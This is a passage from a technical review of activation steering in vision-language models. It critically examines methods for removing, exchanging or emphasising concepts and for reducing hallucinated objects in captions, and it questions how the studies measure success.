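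### Fewer mentions but higher logits

Deng and colleagues had already shown that adding their object directions could make a model name an object. They then used the fixed subtraction to test whether the directions were necessary for naming it, measuring how often the description still mentioned the object. Mentions fell sharply, especially when they subtracted the direction in deeper layers.

They do not report whether the rest of the description stayed accurate. This is a serious gap, because a model that writes nonsense also stops mentioning the object. The fall in mentions shows that the subtraction suppressed the word, but not that the model could still describe everything else.

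Surprisingly, the "logit boost" for the object's name rose at the same time, reaching 10⁶ to 10⁸ in the deeper layers. Deng and colleagues argue that the subtraction removes the object from the residual stream while the image encoder keeps supplying evidence of it through cross-attention layers. In their account, the model then attends too strongly to the image to compensate for the missing concept.

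These models generally place image features in the language model's own sequence, whereas cross-attention layers, in the usual sense, read image vectors stored outside it. Savietto and colleagues describe the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families as projecting image features into the language model's token space, where the model processes them in the same residual stream as the text. Five of the six models that Deng and colleagues tested are Qwen or Gemma models. The sixth, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, belongs to a family whose original design also turns image features into input tokens.

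The explanation could still hold in a modified form. Ordinary attention lets the answer positions read the image tokens, so if the subtraction affects only the answer positions, later layers could still retrieve the object from the image tokens. If the subtraction also affects the image tokens, later layers would have to use any traces of the object left in them. Either way, the model needs enough later layers to retrieve the object. The largest boosts came in the deeper layers, which have few layers after them, and no attention follows the last layer to compensate for the subtraction.

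The rise in the logit is still unexplained. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, subtracting a vector lowers a word's logit by exactly as much as adding it raises the logit. If both operations raise it, either something nonlinear must be involved or the measure is misleading.

One reason to doubt the measure is that it leaves out the other logits. A boost of 10⁶ to 10⁸ is a logit increase of about 14 to 18. Suppose subtraction raises the logit of "pizza" by 15 and every other logit by 20. The boost for "pizza" is then about 3.3 million, yet its odds fall by a factor of about 150, so a starting probability of 50% would drop below 1%. In this case, the model would mention pizza less often despite the higher boost, and it would have no hidden tendency to say "pizza".

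Second, averaging a quantity like this gives enormous weight to rare cases. Deng and colleagues report averages from steering tests on 5,000 samples. If they took an ordinary average of the boosts, a single sample whose logit rose by 25 would bring the average boost to about 14 million, even if the logit fell in the other 4,999. The median change in the logit would show whether the surge is typical.

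Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the compensation from the effects of their interventions and that confirming it would require other methods. One could measure attention from the answer positions to the object's image tokens before and after the subtraction. If the model overcompensates, this attention should increase, and by more than it does after subtracting a random vector of the same length.

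### Exchanging one direction for another

To replace a concept, Savietto and colleagues combine a projection with an addition:

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

Here v_A and v_B are unit vectors in the directions of the old and new concepts, and h·v_A measures how far the activation h extends along v_A. The formula removes that component and adds the same amount along v_B.

In an invented example, the first number of an activation represents red, the second blue and the third "rose". An image token from a red rose has h = (4, 1, 3), and the vectors for red and blue are v_A = (1, 0, 0) and v_B = (0, 1, 0).

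1. The component along red is h·v_A = 4.
2. Taking it out leaves (0, 1, 3).
3. Adding 4 along blue gives (0, 5, 3).

The rose component is still 3, so the model should still detect a rose, but a blue one. The formula leaves a background token such as (0, 1, 0) unchanged, which is an advantage over adding αv, which changes all tokens equally. The formula also has no steering strength to choose.

The result is less tidy if the two directions overlap. After the exchange, the component along the old direction is

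h′·v_A = (h·v_A)(v_A·v_B)

which is zero only if the directions are perpendicular. With v_B = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the rose token becomes (2.4, 4.2, 3) and keeps 60% of its red. Nor does the formula single out one object. If a red car stands behind the rose, its tokens also extend along red, and the exchange should turn the car blue as well. If all tokens share some component along red, even the background shifts toward blue.

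### The colour of real objects

In the test on 60 photographs described earlier, swapping centroid directions made the three models name the new colour in 85–96% of attempts, even though the directions came from synthetic shapes with only one shade of each colour.

The answers were false at least as often as these success rates indicate, because the models had named every colour correctly before steering. An answer that named a third colour counted as a failed exchange, but it was usually wrong too. The strict scoring also rejected specific shades such as "lime".

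The model answered in one word, so this test couldn't show whether the rest of a description can stay accurate. The best evidence that it can is the red rose described as blue, but that is only one example, and fluent text can still get other details wrong.

The exchange acts on the image tokens as they leave the connector, before the language model's first layer. In Gemma 3 12B, the colour exchange almost always worked at this point. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added object directions to a gray image at the same point in Gemma-3-27B, but the model never reported the object. Changing an attribute of an object that the tokens already represent may be easier than adding an object that the image lacks. This is only a plausible explanation, because the experiments also differed in model size, directions and amount of steering.

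Replacing one shape with another in real photographs mostly failed, but success depended heavily on the original shape. With centroid directions in Qwen, the replacement worked in 86% of attempts when the original shape was a star and 68% when it was a heart, but in only 1% when it was a square or a circle. The average over shapes is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular replacement works.

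### Did the other objects stay the same?

The synthetic test did check whether the edit affected one other object. Each image contained 4, 16 or 40 shapes, and replacing object A with an absent object B counted as a success only if the model still answered correctly about a third object, C.

This check was easier to pass than it sounds because the researchers chose A, B and C so that no two shared a colour or a shape. If A is a red square and B a blue triangle, C might be a green star, whose direction has little in common with either. Removing or replacing A is most likely to affect objects that resemble it, such as a red circle, because the directions for "red square" and "red circle" overlap. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the surrounding shapes shared A's colour or shape, but the researchers didn't ask about them.

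If the red circle's tokens extend half as far along the "red square" direction as a red square's do, then by the formula the exchange adds half as much of "blue triangle" to them. The output might then mention a blue circle or a second triangle, or it might not change. Asking about the shapes that resemble A would be a harder test of whether the exchange is as precise as the scores suggest.

### Turning off a named feature

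In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) built a captioning model in which a person can find a concept by name and turn it off. CFM (concept foundation model) is a CLIP image encoder followed by a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features. It splits an image into 196 patches and represents each with about 12 active features. The researchers named each feature by comparing it with the CLIP vectors of a large list of words. They then trained a connector and Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to write captions from the patch vectors that the autoencoder rebuilds.

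Pach and colleagues attached their autoencoder to an existing VLM that had never been trained on rebuilt activations. The CFM captioner was trained on them, so the effect of turning off a feature isn't mixed up with the effect of an unfamiliar input. Its captions were about as good as those of a captioner using the original encoder.

In one example, an image contains a cake and a drink. Turning off the concept "cake" removed the cake from the caption and kept the drink, and turning off "drink" did the reverse. Checking both directions rules out that the captioner just wrote less or always dropped the same object. But the example covers only two objects in one image, so it can't show how often other details stay in the caption.

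CFM also suggests that removing a concept can make a caption vaguer instead of making it omit the object. Wittenmayer and colleagues found that many specific features have more general "parent" features, such as "ship boat" for "sailboat", which are usually active in the same patches. With only "sailboat" turned off, the captioner could still write "a boat on the water", which is true but less informative. Removing the boat from the caption would probably require turning off the parent too, which might affect a ferry elsewhere in the picture. A count of omitted objects needs a rule for such cases, since "boat" still covers the sailboat.

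### Suppressing the true label and boosting another

In the Sparse CLIP test, Qin and colleagues turned off the features for a photograph's true label and turned up those for a random label. To find a label's features, they fed its name to the text encoder and took the features that activated most strongly. This works because they trained the image and text encoders together with sparse features, most of which respond to both pictures and words. These shared features avoid the mismatch between text and visual directions that made text directions ineffective when applied to Gemma's image tokens.

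The answers moved away from the true label and toward the random one. Changing one or two features and setting the boosted ones to 2.0 gave the best balance. At higher values, changing more features sharply increased the risk of abnormally long answers.

Qin and colleagues conclude that turning off a concept's features effectively removes it from the output. Their large test can't establish this, because they suppressed one label and boosted another at the same time. If the model answers "teapot" for a photograph of a dog, its answer has moved away from "dog" whether or not the suppression did anything. The shift away from the true label also grew with the strength of the boost, so at least part of it came from the new concept. The researchers show suppression alone in individual examples, including one where they suppress "password" for security reasons, but these don't give a success rate.

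The test also doesn't show whether the steered model could still describe the rest of the image. Qin and colleagues asked only for a short answer about the main subject, so the model had no reason to mention the sofa behind the dog. Running the suppression alone and asking for a full description would show whether the dog disappears without a competing concept and whether the model still mentions the sofa.

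## Can steering change tone or emphasis and leave the facts alone?

In principle it can, because a caption states only a few of the many things that are true of an image. Given a photograph of two zebras by a dirt road, a steered model could describe the dust or the time of day instead of the stripes without writing anything false.

Whether steering can leave the facts alone depends on what the direction represents. A direction for "pizza" pushes the model to mention a specific thing. With a direction for "mention a colour", the model still has to choose the colour, and it can base that choice on the image tokens.

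Whether a real direction leaves the colour open depends on the examples behind it. Suppose that mentioning any colour adds a vector m to the activation, and that naming a particular colour c adds a further vector v_c. If a share p_c of the colourful examples name c, the average difference between examples with and without a colour is

v = m + Σ_c p_c v_c

If half of the examples say "white", then v contains half of the white direction, and adding it also pushes the caption of a green bus toward "white". A style direction can therefore include factual content, just as a pizza direction can include a table. If the examples mention every colour equally often, v contains the same amount of each and favours none.

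### Steering toward colours, places and sentiments

Khayatan and colleagues tried this with LLaVA-1.5 and COCO photographs. Their steering vector, s, is the mean activation for samples with captions in the target style minus the mean for random samples. A few hundred examples were enough to compute it. For captions, steering worked best at layer 20. The researchers added s with α = 1 at every position, including the image tokens.

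A caption counted as belonging to a style if it contained at least one word from that style's list, such as "red" for colours, "beach" for places or "happy" for sentiments.

| Steered toward | Captions with a place word | Captions with a colour word | Captions with a sentiment word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 430 | 1,309 | 2 |
| Places | 796 | 1,077 | 1 |
| Colours | 488 | 2,561 | 1 |
| Sentiments | 393 | 1,040 | 48 |

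The supplement by Khayatan and colleagues gives a sample of 3,000 photographs for COCO. If the counts cover all of them, the share of captions with colour words rose from 44% to 85%, and the share with place words rose from 14% to 27%. The share with sentiment words reached only 1.6%.

Setting α = 1 adds a smaller share of the style difference for colours than for sentiments, because more of the random samples already mention colours. If a share r of the random samples has the target style, s is (1 − r) times the difference between captions with and without that style. That is about 56% of the difference for colours and nearly all of it for sentiments, so this scaling doesn't explain the weak result for sentiments. A shortage of examples may explain it. If the model uses a sentiment word in 2 of 3,000 captions, it would probably use one in fewer than a hundred captions across the whole COCO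 training set, though the researchers may have used human captions to find their examples.

Steering a model to emphasise one kind of detail can make it mention another less. Steering toward sentiments gave 46 more captions a sentiment word, while at least 269 lost their colour words. Some of those colours may have been wrong, but where they were right, the steered captions omit correct details.

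The published examples show the same trade:

- **Colours:** "a large sign that says public market center" became "a large red sign" with the same text. The wording matches the sign at Pike Place Market in Seattle, which has red letters, so the added word is probably true.
- **Places:** a woman looking at her phone "while holding a glass" became a woman looking at her phone "in a crowded area". The crowd may well be visible, but the glass is gone.
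- **Sentiments:** "an elderly man and woman sit on a couch" became "a man and woman sit on a couch and smile". A smile is something one can check in the photograph. The couple's age has disappeared.

These examples also show the limits of counting words. "Crowded area" contains no word from the published list of places, whereas the sign's caption would count as a place caption because it contains "market". "Orange" counts as a colour even when it is a fruit. A caption that calls a red sign green scores the same as one that calls it red.

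CIDEr, the measure of caption quality, can't reliably show whether added details are true. If none of the human captions mentions the colour of a sign, "red sign" and "green sign" lower the score by about the same amount. A small fall in the score could therefore come from true details that the human writers left out or from false ones.

Khayatan and colleagues did measure accuracy when they steered toward a specific colour. With a vector that leads from "white" to "black", LLaVA answered "black" 441 more times to questions about images, but "white" only 98 fewer times. Most of the new "black" answers therefore replaced something other than "white". Accuracy on questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no fell from 71% to 58%, as one would expect when a vector pushes the model toward a specific colour. No comparable accuracy figure exists for the general colour direction, so captions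 steered with it could be much more accurate than those steered toward a specific colour, or only somewhat more.

### Making a description more general

The safest change in wording is to replace a term with a more general one, which makes the caption less specific but can't make a true claim false. If "a young boy" is true of an image, "a child" is true as well.

Khayatan and colleagues used steering to remove gendered words from captions. A single vector from gendered to neutral captions made 232 of LLaVA's 794 gendered captions neutral. A finer method converted 632. It grouped the activations for each kind of caption into five clusters, matched each gendered cluster with the most similar neutral one, and used the difference between each pair as a steering vector. The finer method did less well on two other VLMs, converting 315 of 815 captions for Idefics2 and 300 of 926 for Qwen2-VL.

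In the best examples, only the intended word changes, as when "a man riding a dirt bike on a beach" becomes "a person riding a dirt bike on a beach". In other examples from the supplement, steering changes much more. The single vector changed "A man in a red jacket is skiing down a snowy hill" to "a skier in a red jacket", which is ideal. The finer method's caption left out the jacket and added trees in the background. In another case, a boy in pajamas playing a video game on a television became a child playing "on a nintendo wii".

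The trees and the Wii may be in the photographs, but mentioning them adds factual claims that have nothing to do with gender, and counting converted captions does not penalize those additions. Because the model generates each word based partly on the words before it, even a change as safe as "man" to "skier" can alter the rest of the sentence.

### Turning attention heads up or down

Another method scales the outputs of selected attention heads instead of adding a concept vector. The attention step in each layer has several heads, which separately gather information from other positions and add their outputs to the residual stream. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that specialise in a particular kind of word and multiplied their outputs by a number α. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), presents the same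 experiments.

To find the colour heads, they used the matrix that converts the model's final activation into a score for each token. Each row of this matrix is the direction of one token. They kept only the rows for colour words and measured the share of the variation in each head's output that a combination of those rows could reproduce. They took the heads with the highest share as the colour heads.

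If oₖ is the output of head k and S is the set of chosen heads in a layer, the immediate change to the residual stream is

h′ = h + (α − 1) Σ oₖ, summed over k in S

Setting α to −1 reverses the sign of the heads' output, and setting it to 5 multiplies the output by five. Unlike adding the fixed vector αv, this makes a change that depends on the image. If the heads contribute "pink" for a pink sweater, amplifying them strengthens pink rather than colour in general or the most common colour. This is a good reason to expect more accurate details than a fixed vector would produce.

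Amplifying the heads doesn't guarantee accurate captions, because it also strengthens their mistakes. Suppose the heads contribute 1.0 toward "pink" for a pink sweater and 0.3 toward "blue" for a grey wall. Multiplying by 5 raises these to 5.0 and 1.5. "Pink" is now even further ahead for the sweater, but 1.5 might be enough to put a blue wall into the caption.

Basile and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-NeXT-7B with photographs from Flickr30k, a captioning dataset. They chose heads for colours, sentiments and quantities, taking the colour and sentiment word lists from Khayatan and colleagues, and used random heads from the same layers as a control. Reversing 16 heads removed almost all the targeted words while CIDEr stayed at 80% or more of its original value. Amplifying 32 heads with α = 5 increased the targeted words by more than 60%. According to Maiorca, amplifying the colour heads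 with α up to 5 lowered CIDEr by at most 12%.

The two works print the same captions for two photographs:

| Heads | Unchanged | Reversed | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater." | "A small dachshund wearing a sweater." | "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater." |
| Sentiments | "A young woman with long brown hair and a smile." | "Girl with long brown hair blowing in the wind." | "A happy girl with long hair and a big smile." |

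Reversing the colour heads removed a colour from the caption and changed nothing else, as intended. Amplifying them added the colour of the dog's coat, black and brown. This is a common coat for a dachshund, and anyone can check it against the photograph, so it is the kind of detail that steering ought to add. But amplifying the heads also removed the dog's small size and breed from the caption.

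The sentiment heads had less predictable effects. Reversing them removed the smile from the caption, as intended, but added hair "blowing in the wind", a claim about the photograph that has no obvious connection with sentiment. So a method that only suppresses words can still add a detail that may be false. When the heads were amplified, the caption called the woman "happy" and no longer said her hair was brown.

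### Is the girl happy?

A photograph shows happiness only indirectly, through signs such as a smile. If a steered model writes "a happy girl", the phrase may be a fair reading of the girl's face, or the model may have written "happy" because the steering favours such words. People smile for cameras whatever they feel, so even a careful human judge might not be able to tell which.

The word lists hide this problem because the sentiment list mixes visible things, such as "smile", "frown" and "tears", with interpretations, such as "happy", "lonely" and "hopeful". It also contains "destiny" and "wisdom", which few photographs could confirm or refute. A rise in the total could therefore mean that the captions include more visible details or more invented ones. Deng and colleagues found success rates of 75% for emotions and 26% for styles, but these figures have a similar limitation because their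 judge never saw the images.

Steering can make a mood word less informative even when the word is correct. In an invented example, half of the people in a set of photographs are smiling. An unsteered model writes "happy" for 40% of the smiling people and 2% of the others, so about 95% of its "happy" captions describe smiling people. A steered model writes "happy" for 90% of the smiling people and 60% of the others, so the figure drops to 60%. If both models call a smiling girl "happy", a reader who can't see the photograph learns much less from the steered model's caption.

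This suggests a rough way to tell whether the model is describing the mood in a photograph or inventing it. If steering the model toward sadness changes its caption for the same photograph from "a happy girl" to "a sad girl", the mood came from the steering. If the model mentions her smile less often but never calls her sad, the image is still constraining the caption.

### Steering with a pair of sentences

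Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SteerVLM*, steer toward moods and opinions that are further still from anything visible. The user supplies a target sentence, such as "Learning new skills is overwhelming", and a converse one, such as "Learning new skills is exciting". A small trained module compares the activations of these sentences with the model's current activation and calculates the change for every token:

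z = x + λ(g ⊙ s)

Here x is the output of the attention step in a layer, s is the proposed change, and g is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the change to apply in each dimension. The user can set the overall strength λ. The same module works at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and has 0.14% as many parameters as the model. The model's own weights don't change.

The researchers trained the module on their own dataset, VNIA (Visual Narrative Intent Alignment). They took 61,391 images from a collection of captioned web pictures and paired them with contrasting sentences, most of them about everyday activities. They used CLIP to choose sentences related to each image but not obviously linked to it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger VLM, then wrote the steered responses, some as descriptions and some as short stories. The module learned to make LLaVA's text resemble these responses.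 The researchers note that the responses may contain hallucinations, so the module may have learned to imitate false details along with the tone.

In one example, the researchers steered the model toward "overwhelming" while it described a performer on a stage. It wrote of an uncertain expression, an intense atmosphere and a person "possibly feeling the weight of the moment". When the researchers used a written instruction instead, the model described a man in a black shirt with his arms in the air, possibly out of excitement. The printed part of the steered description mentions neither the shirt nor the raised arms. The arms are the more important omission because they are visible evidence against the mood the steering called for. The word "possibly" also makes the steered claims almost impossible to refute.

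In a second example, the user asked for a short story about a Ferris wheel, and the model was steered toward "Bright colors are energizing". At λ = 0, the model described a colourful Ferris wheel. At λ = 1, it added riders with smiles "as bright as the lights". How to judge this addition depends on what the user asked for. A story can invent smiles, but if this were a caption, one would have to check whether any faces are visible.

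In the main evaluation, an automatic judge rated how well the steering worked on five pairs of sentences, with 20 samples each. SteerVLM scored 0.71 out of 1, and the best competing method, contrastive activation addition, scored 0.57. In a blind test on two of the pairs, people following the same instructions as the judge gave them 7.1 and 6.2 out of 10. Siyakumar and colleagues name the judge as o4-mini in one place and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in another. If the judge was Qwen, it had also generated the training responses and may have scored text like its own more highly.

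These scores don't establish that the descriptions stayed accurate. The researchers tested for false objects with POPE, but in that test they steered with a different set of sentences, about hallucination. A model that correctly answers "Is there a chair?" when steered toward truthfulness could still misdescribe a performer when steered toward "overwhelming".

### Changing where the model looks

Another way to change emphasis is to control which part of the image the model reads. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) did this by redirecting attention, without adding anything that represents a concept.

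They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B and comic strips of six panels. To find the relevant heads, they asked about each panel in turn and recorded how much attention each head paid to it:

gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

Aₖₖ is the attention that a head gives to panel k when the question is about panel k. The 100 heads with the highest scores, out of 1,152, also shifted their attention from panel to panel as the model described each one in turn. The researchers then forced these heads to take image information only from a chosen panel. When asked about the main action in the whole strip, the model described the chosen panel in 83% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. Redirecting random heads didn't work, and redirecting all the heads made the output nonsensical.

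On COCO photographs, the researchers directed the heads to the box around a labelled object and asked the model what was there. It named the object in 76.5% of cases (80% for large objects and 62% for small ones), compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads.

Unlike a success with a pizza vector, a success here is a true mention, because the object really is in the box. However, the researchers checked only that one object, and in their street-scene example the steered lists contain repetitions such as "bike, bike" and "boat, boat". Restricting a description to one region also omits the rest of the image by design.

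Redirecting a model's attention can still lead it to make false statements about position. In one run, the researchers pointed the attention heads at a new panel every 50 tokens, in a scrambled order. The model described the panels it was directed to but kept numbering them 1, 2, 3, so an accurate description could have the wrong panel number.

In the same work, Gandikota and Bau got a similar result with an ordinary steering vector, which they made by averaging the difference in activations between prompts with and without the instruction to read the comic in reverse. Adding this vector in any one of layers 20 to 28 made the model describe the panels from last to first, which changes the order but not necessarily the facts. But when they asked for the label on a particular panel, the same vector made the model count from the wrong end and give a false answer. The method had a 91% success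 rate for exact reversal but worked much less well for the other 719 possible orders.

Attention redirection may not work for every captioning model. It reached 63–83% in the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL models tested, but only 39% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where redirecting other heads gave 27%. The researchers suggest that the heads it relies on develop only when the image encoder is trained together with the language model, but they haven't tested this in a controlled comparison.

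*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) finds that the gaze heads mainly read the chosen region, while largely separate heads bind pieces of information together and pass the result on. Directing the model to the right part of a photograph therefore doesn't ensure that it describes that part correctly. Gandikota and Bau leave open whether the gaze heads play any role in hallucination.

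## Can steering make captions more accurate?

Steering can reduce false mentions in captions. The largest reductions are on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and those on newer models are mostly small. Part of the reduction occurs because steered captions contain less detail.

To try to make captions more accurate, researchers add a direction that represents the difference between accurate and hallucinated descriptions, or reliance on the image. They usually find this direction by comparing average activations, as they would for any other concept.

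Such a vector is usually the same for every photograph, so it carries no information about whether a particular photograph contains a bench. It can only change the model's general behavior, such as how much it relies on the image tokens, how readily it mentions uncertain objects, or how soon it stops writing. Researchers want the model to rely more on the image. But leaving out uncertain objects or stopping sooner also reduces false mentions and causes more omissions, so a lower CHAIR score doesn't show which behavior changed.

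### Visual and textual intervention

Liu, Ye and colleagues introduced visual and textual intervention (VTI) in 2024, in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, and later researchers often compare their own methods with it. VTI uses a textual and a visual vector. For the textual vector, the model processes accurate and hallucinated descriptions of the same images. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, write it as

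v_text = mean[h(accurate) − h(hallucinated)]

The visual vector comes from comparing images with randomly masked copies and is meant to make the image features more stable. VTI adds the visual vector in the image encoder and the textual vector in every layer of the language model.

Three teams have since reported how VTI changes the captions of LLaVA-1.5: Wu and colleagues; Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*; and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*. In each test, the model could write up to 512 tokens.

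| Team | Images | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 100 | 54.0% → 35.0% | 15.8% → 15.6% |
| Yin and colleagues | 500 | 51.0% → 35.8% | 15.2% → 11.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | 48.8% → 40.7% | 13.4% → 12.0% |

VTI reduced the share of captions with false objects in every test, but the reduction varied from 8 to 19 percentage points. In the smallest test, that share fell sharply while the share of object mentions that were false hardly changed. This would happen if errors were independent and each caption named about 2.5 objects instead of 4.5, with the same error rate per object. It could also happen if the errors were concentrated in fewer captions. Zhang and colleagues measured caption length and found that VTI reduced it by 19%.

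VTI also harmed other abilities. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 70.2 to 56.4 on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, with answers graded by a language model. This shows that the vectors affect much more than false mentions, though it doesn't prove that the model's captions got worse.

### Clean images and noised images

Yin and colleagues' method, Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering, adds a vector for truthfulness and one for visual perception to the outputs of selected attention heads.

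To steer for truthfulness, the researchers took questions from two benchmarks, SEED and AMBER, and sorted them by meaning into four groups. They gave the model each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, then averaged the difference in activations at the last token to get a vector for each group. When a user makes a request, the method uses the vector from the group that most resembles the request.

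The visual perception vector comes from a contrast between clean and noised images:

v = h(clean image, true objects) − h(noised image, false objects)

An object detector lists the objects in the clean image, and the list completes the sentence "The image depicts …". The sentence paired with the noised copy lists the same number of objects that aren't in the image. The two inputs therefore differ in both image quality and whether the text is true, so the vector doesn't isolate the effect of image noise on the model.

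The truthfulness vector did most of the work. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced CHAIR per caption from 51.0% to 34.2% by itself, whereas the visual vector reduced it to 42.4%. Together they brought it down to 30.8%. Most of the other models improved much less:

| Model | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.0% → 30.8% | 15.2% → 11.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45.0% → 38.0% | 11.8% → 10.8% |
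| Mantis | 44.6% → 34.8% | 12.7% → 9.7% |
| Idefics3 | 49.9% → 45.2% | 8.8% → 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4% → 43.2% | 10.0% → 9.5% |
| InternVL3 | 28.4% → 26.4% | 7.6% → 6.9% |

The tests used 500 images, so the improvement for InternVL3 amounts to ten captions. Yin and colleagues don't report recall or caption length for these tests, so the steered captions may also mention fewer of the objects that are actually in the images.

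Choosing a vector to suit each request should make little difference in captioning, because the choice depends only on the request's text. If every photograph comes with the same instruction, the method always picks the same vector. The researchers compared choosing a vector for each request with using a fixed one on MME, a set of yes/no questions.

They also report a large improvement in descriptions of images from the AMBER benchmark, whose own CHAIR score fell from 11.6 to 4.9. But some of the questions used to build the truthfulness vector came from AMBER, so this is not an independent test.

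### Removing the language prior

Wu and colleagues argue that a direction for visual information also contains a "language prior", the model's tendency to guess what is usually in a scene. Their method, Revis, tries to remove this part. It starts with two vectors, each an average over 100 examples at the last token:

v_raw = mean[h(image, true caption) − h(no image, true caption)]

v_prior = mean[h(no image, hallucinated caption) − h(no image, refusal)]

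The raw visual vector is the change that an image makes when the text stays the same. The prior vector compares invented descriptions with replies such as "I don't see any image here." Revis then subtracts the part of the first vector that lies along the second:

v_vis = v_raw − (v_raw·v_prior / |v_prior|²) v_prior

This is an orthogonal projection, the same operation that removes the table component from a pizza direction. In an invented example, v_raw = (4, 3) and v_prior = (1, 2).

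1. The dot product is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10, and the squared length of v_prior is 1 + 4 = 5.
2. The multiple to subtract is therefore 10/5 = 2, which gives 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4).
3. The result is (4, 3) − (2, 4) = (2, −1).

The new vector is perpendicular to the prior, since 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0.

Wu and colleagues found that the raw vector gets worse quickly above a strength of 0.5. At about 0.7, CHAIR falls to zero, but only because the model's output is empty or endlessly repetitive. The projected vector stays stable at much higher strengths, which the researchers take as evidence that the prior caused the collapse.

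A simpler explanation for part of this difference is that projection shortens the raw vector unless it was already perpendicular to the prior. In the example, the raw vector has length 5 and the projected one about 2.2, so a strength of 0.7 with the raw vector adds about as much as a strength of 1.6 with the projected one. The more the raw vector overlaps with the prior, the more projection shortens it, and the researchers report a high overlap in deep layers. Comparing the two vectors at equal length would show how much of the stability comes from removing the prior.

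The prior vector may also represent more than guessing. Hallucinated captions differ from refusals in length, wording and purpose, so removing the vector could also remove part of what makes a text a description. Comparing hallucinated captions with true ones, both without the image, would avoid this problem.

Revis adds the projected vector at a single layer near the end of the model, and only when the current activation points too far away from that vector. The researchers used activations from yes/no answers to set the threshold for "too far". This threshold is essential for LLaVA-1.5. Without it, one caption broke off into endless repetitions of "until". The threshold made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

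Revis steers at a late layer, which casts doubt on the claim that it restores visual information. Few layers remain to attend to the image tokens again, so the vector probably works mostly by changing how likely certain words are, whatever the picture shows. This fits one of the researchers' own examples, in which LLaVA-1.5, steered at a strength of 1.5, answered a request to describe a girl on a tennis court with just "image.jpg)". Wu and colleagues speculate that the vector represents the idea of an image.

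At a steering strength of 1.1, the model wrote a more useful caption for the same photograph. The caption included a yellow racquet, a white shirt and practice cones, all missing from the unsteered caption, but left out the chain-link fence.

The researchers tested seven models on 100 COCO photographs. The figures for the Qwen and LLaVA models come from captions of up to 512 tokens.

| Model | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object |
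|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54% → 30% | 15.8% → 14.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30% → 26% | 7.5% → 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% → 25% | 8.1% → 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52% → 46% | 11.1% → 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% → 43% | 9.1% → 7.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 29% → 24% | 8.4% → 7.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30% → 23% | 9.1% → 5.7% |

In all seven models, fewer captions contained false objects with steering, and this consistency is better evidence than most of the individual models' results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, produced only six fewer such captions. If steering corrected ten captions and spoiled four, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 18% of the time.

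Results at other strengths also suggest that this improvement is partly luck. The researchers used a strength of 1.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gave 25%, but 1.4 gave 29% and 1.8 gave 30%. The average over the six strengths they tried is about 28%, so the average gain is about three points instead of six.

The two versions of CHAIR also did not improve together in every model. In InternVL3.5, both fell considerably, which is consistent with more reliable object mentions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR per object did not improve, and in LLaVA-1.5 it improved much less than CHAIR per caption. The captions from these two models may just name fewer objects, as with VTI. Wu and colleagues report no recall or caption length figures that would show whether this happened.

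### A vector learned from one image

A researcher can also train a vector directly to make accurate captions more likely. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) does this with a single image.

They generated several answers for each candidate image and chose the image whose answers varied most in CHAIR score. Some of the model's answers describe such an image well and others badly, which gives the researchers a good and a bad example. For the image they show, the good description mentions two giraffes on a hillside, and the bad one adds an ostrich.

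They then adjusted the vector v to make the good description more likely and the bad one less likely. Leaving out one term, the quantity they minimised is

L = −Σ log P(good word; v) − Σ log(1 − P(bad word; v))

where P is the probability of each word given the words before it. The missing term keeps v close to an "anchor". To compute the anchor, the researchers have an image generator draw the model's own caption, and then compare the image tokens of the original and the drawing. If the caption mentions an ostrich, the drawing should contain one too, so the difference between the images carries information about the error.

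The result is one vector of 4,096 numbers, which they add to the image tokens of every new photograph. On 500 COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5 improved considerably:

| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.0% | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| Steered | 28.8% | 7.7% | 77.3% |

Both versions of CHAIR fell by about 45%, so the objects that the model names are more likely to be in the image, but it also names fewer of the objects that are there.

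Shi and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which rises from 73.0 to 79.5. But they compute precision as one minus the average of the two CHAIR scores, which mixes a share of captions with a share of objects. If precision is instead one minus the per-object CHAIR score, F1 rises only from 83.4 to 84.1, because the fall in recall cancels most of the gain in precision.

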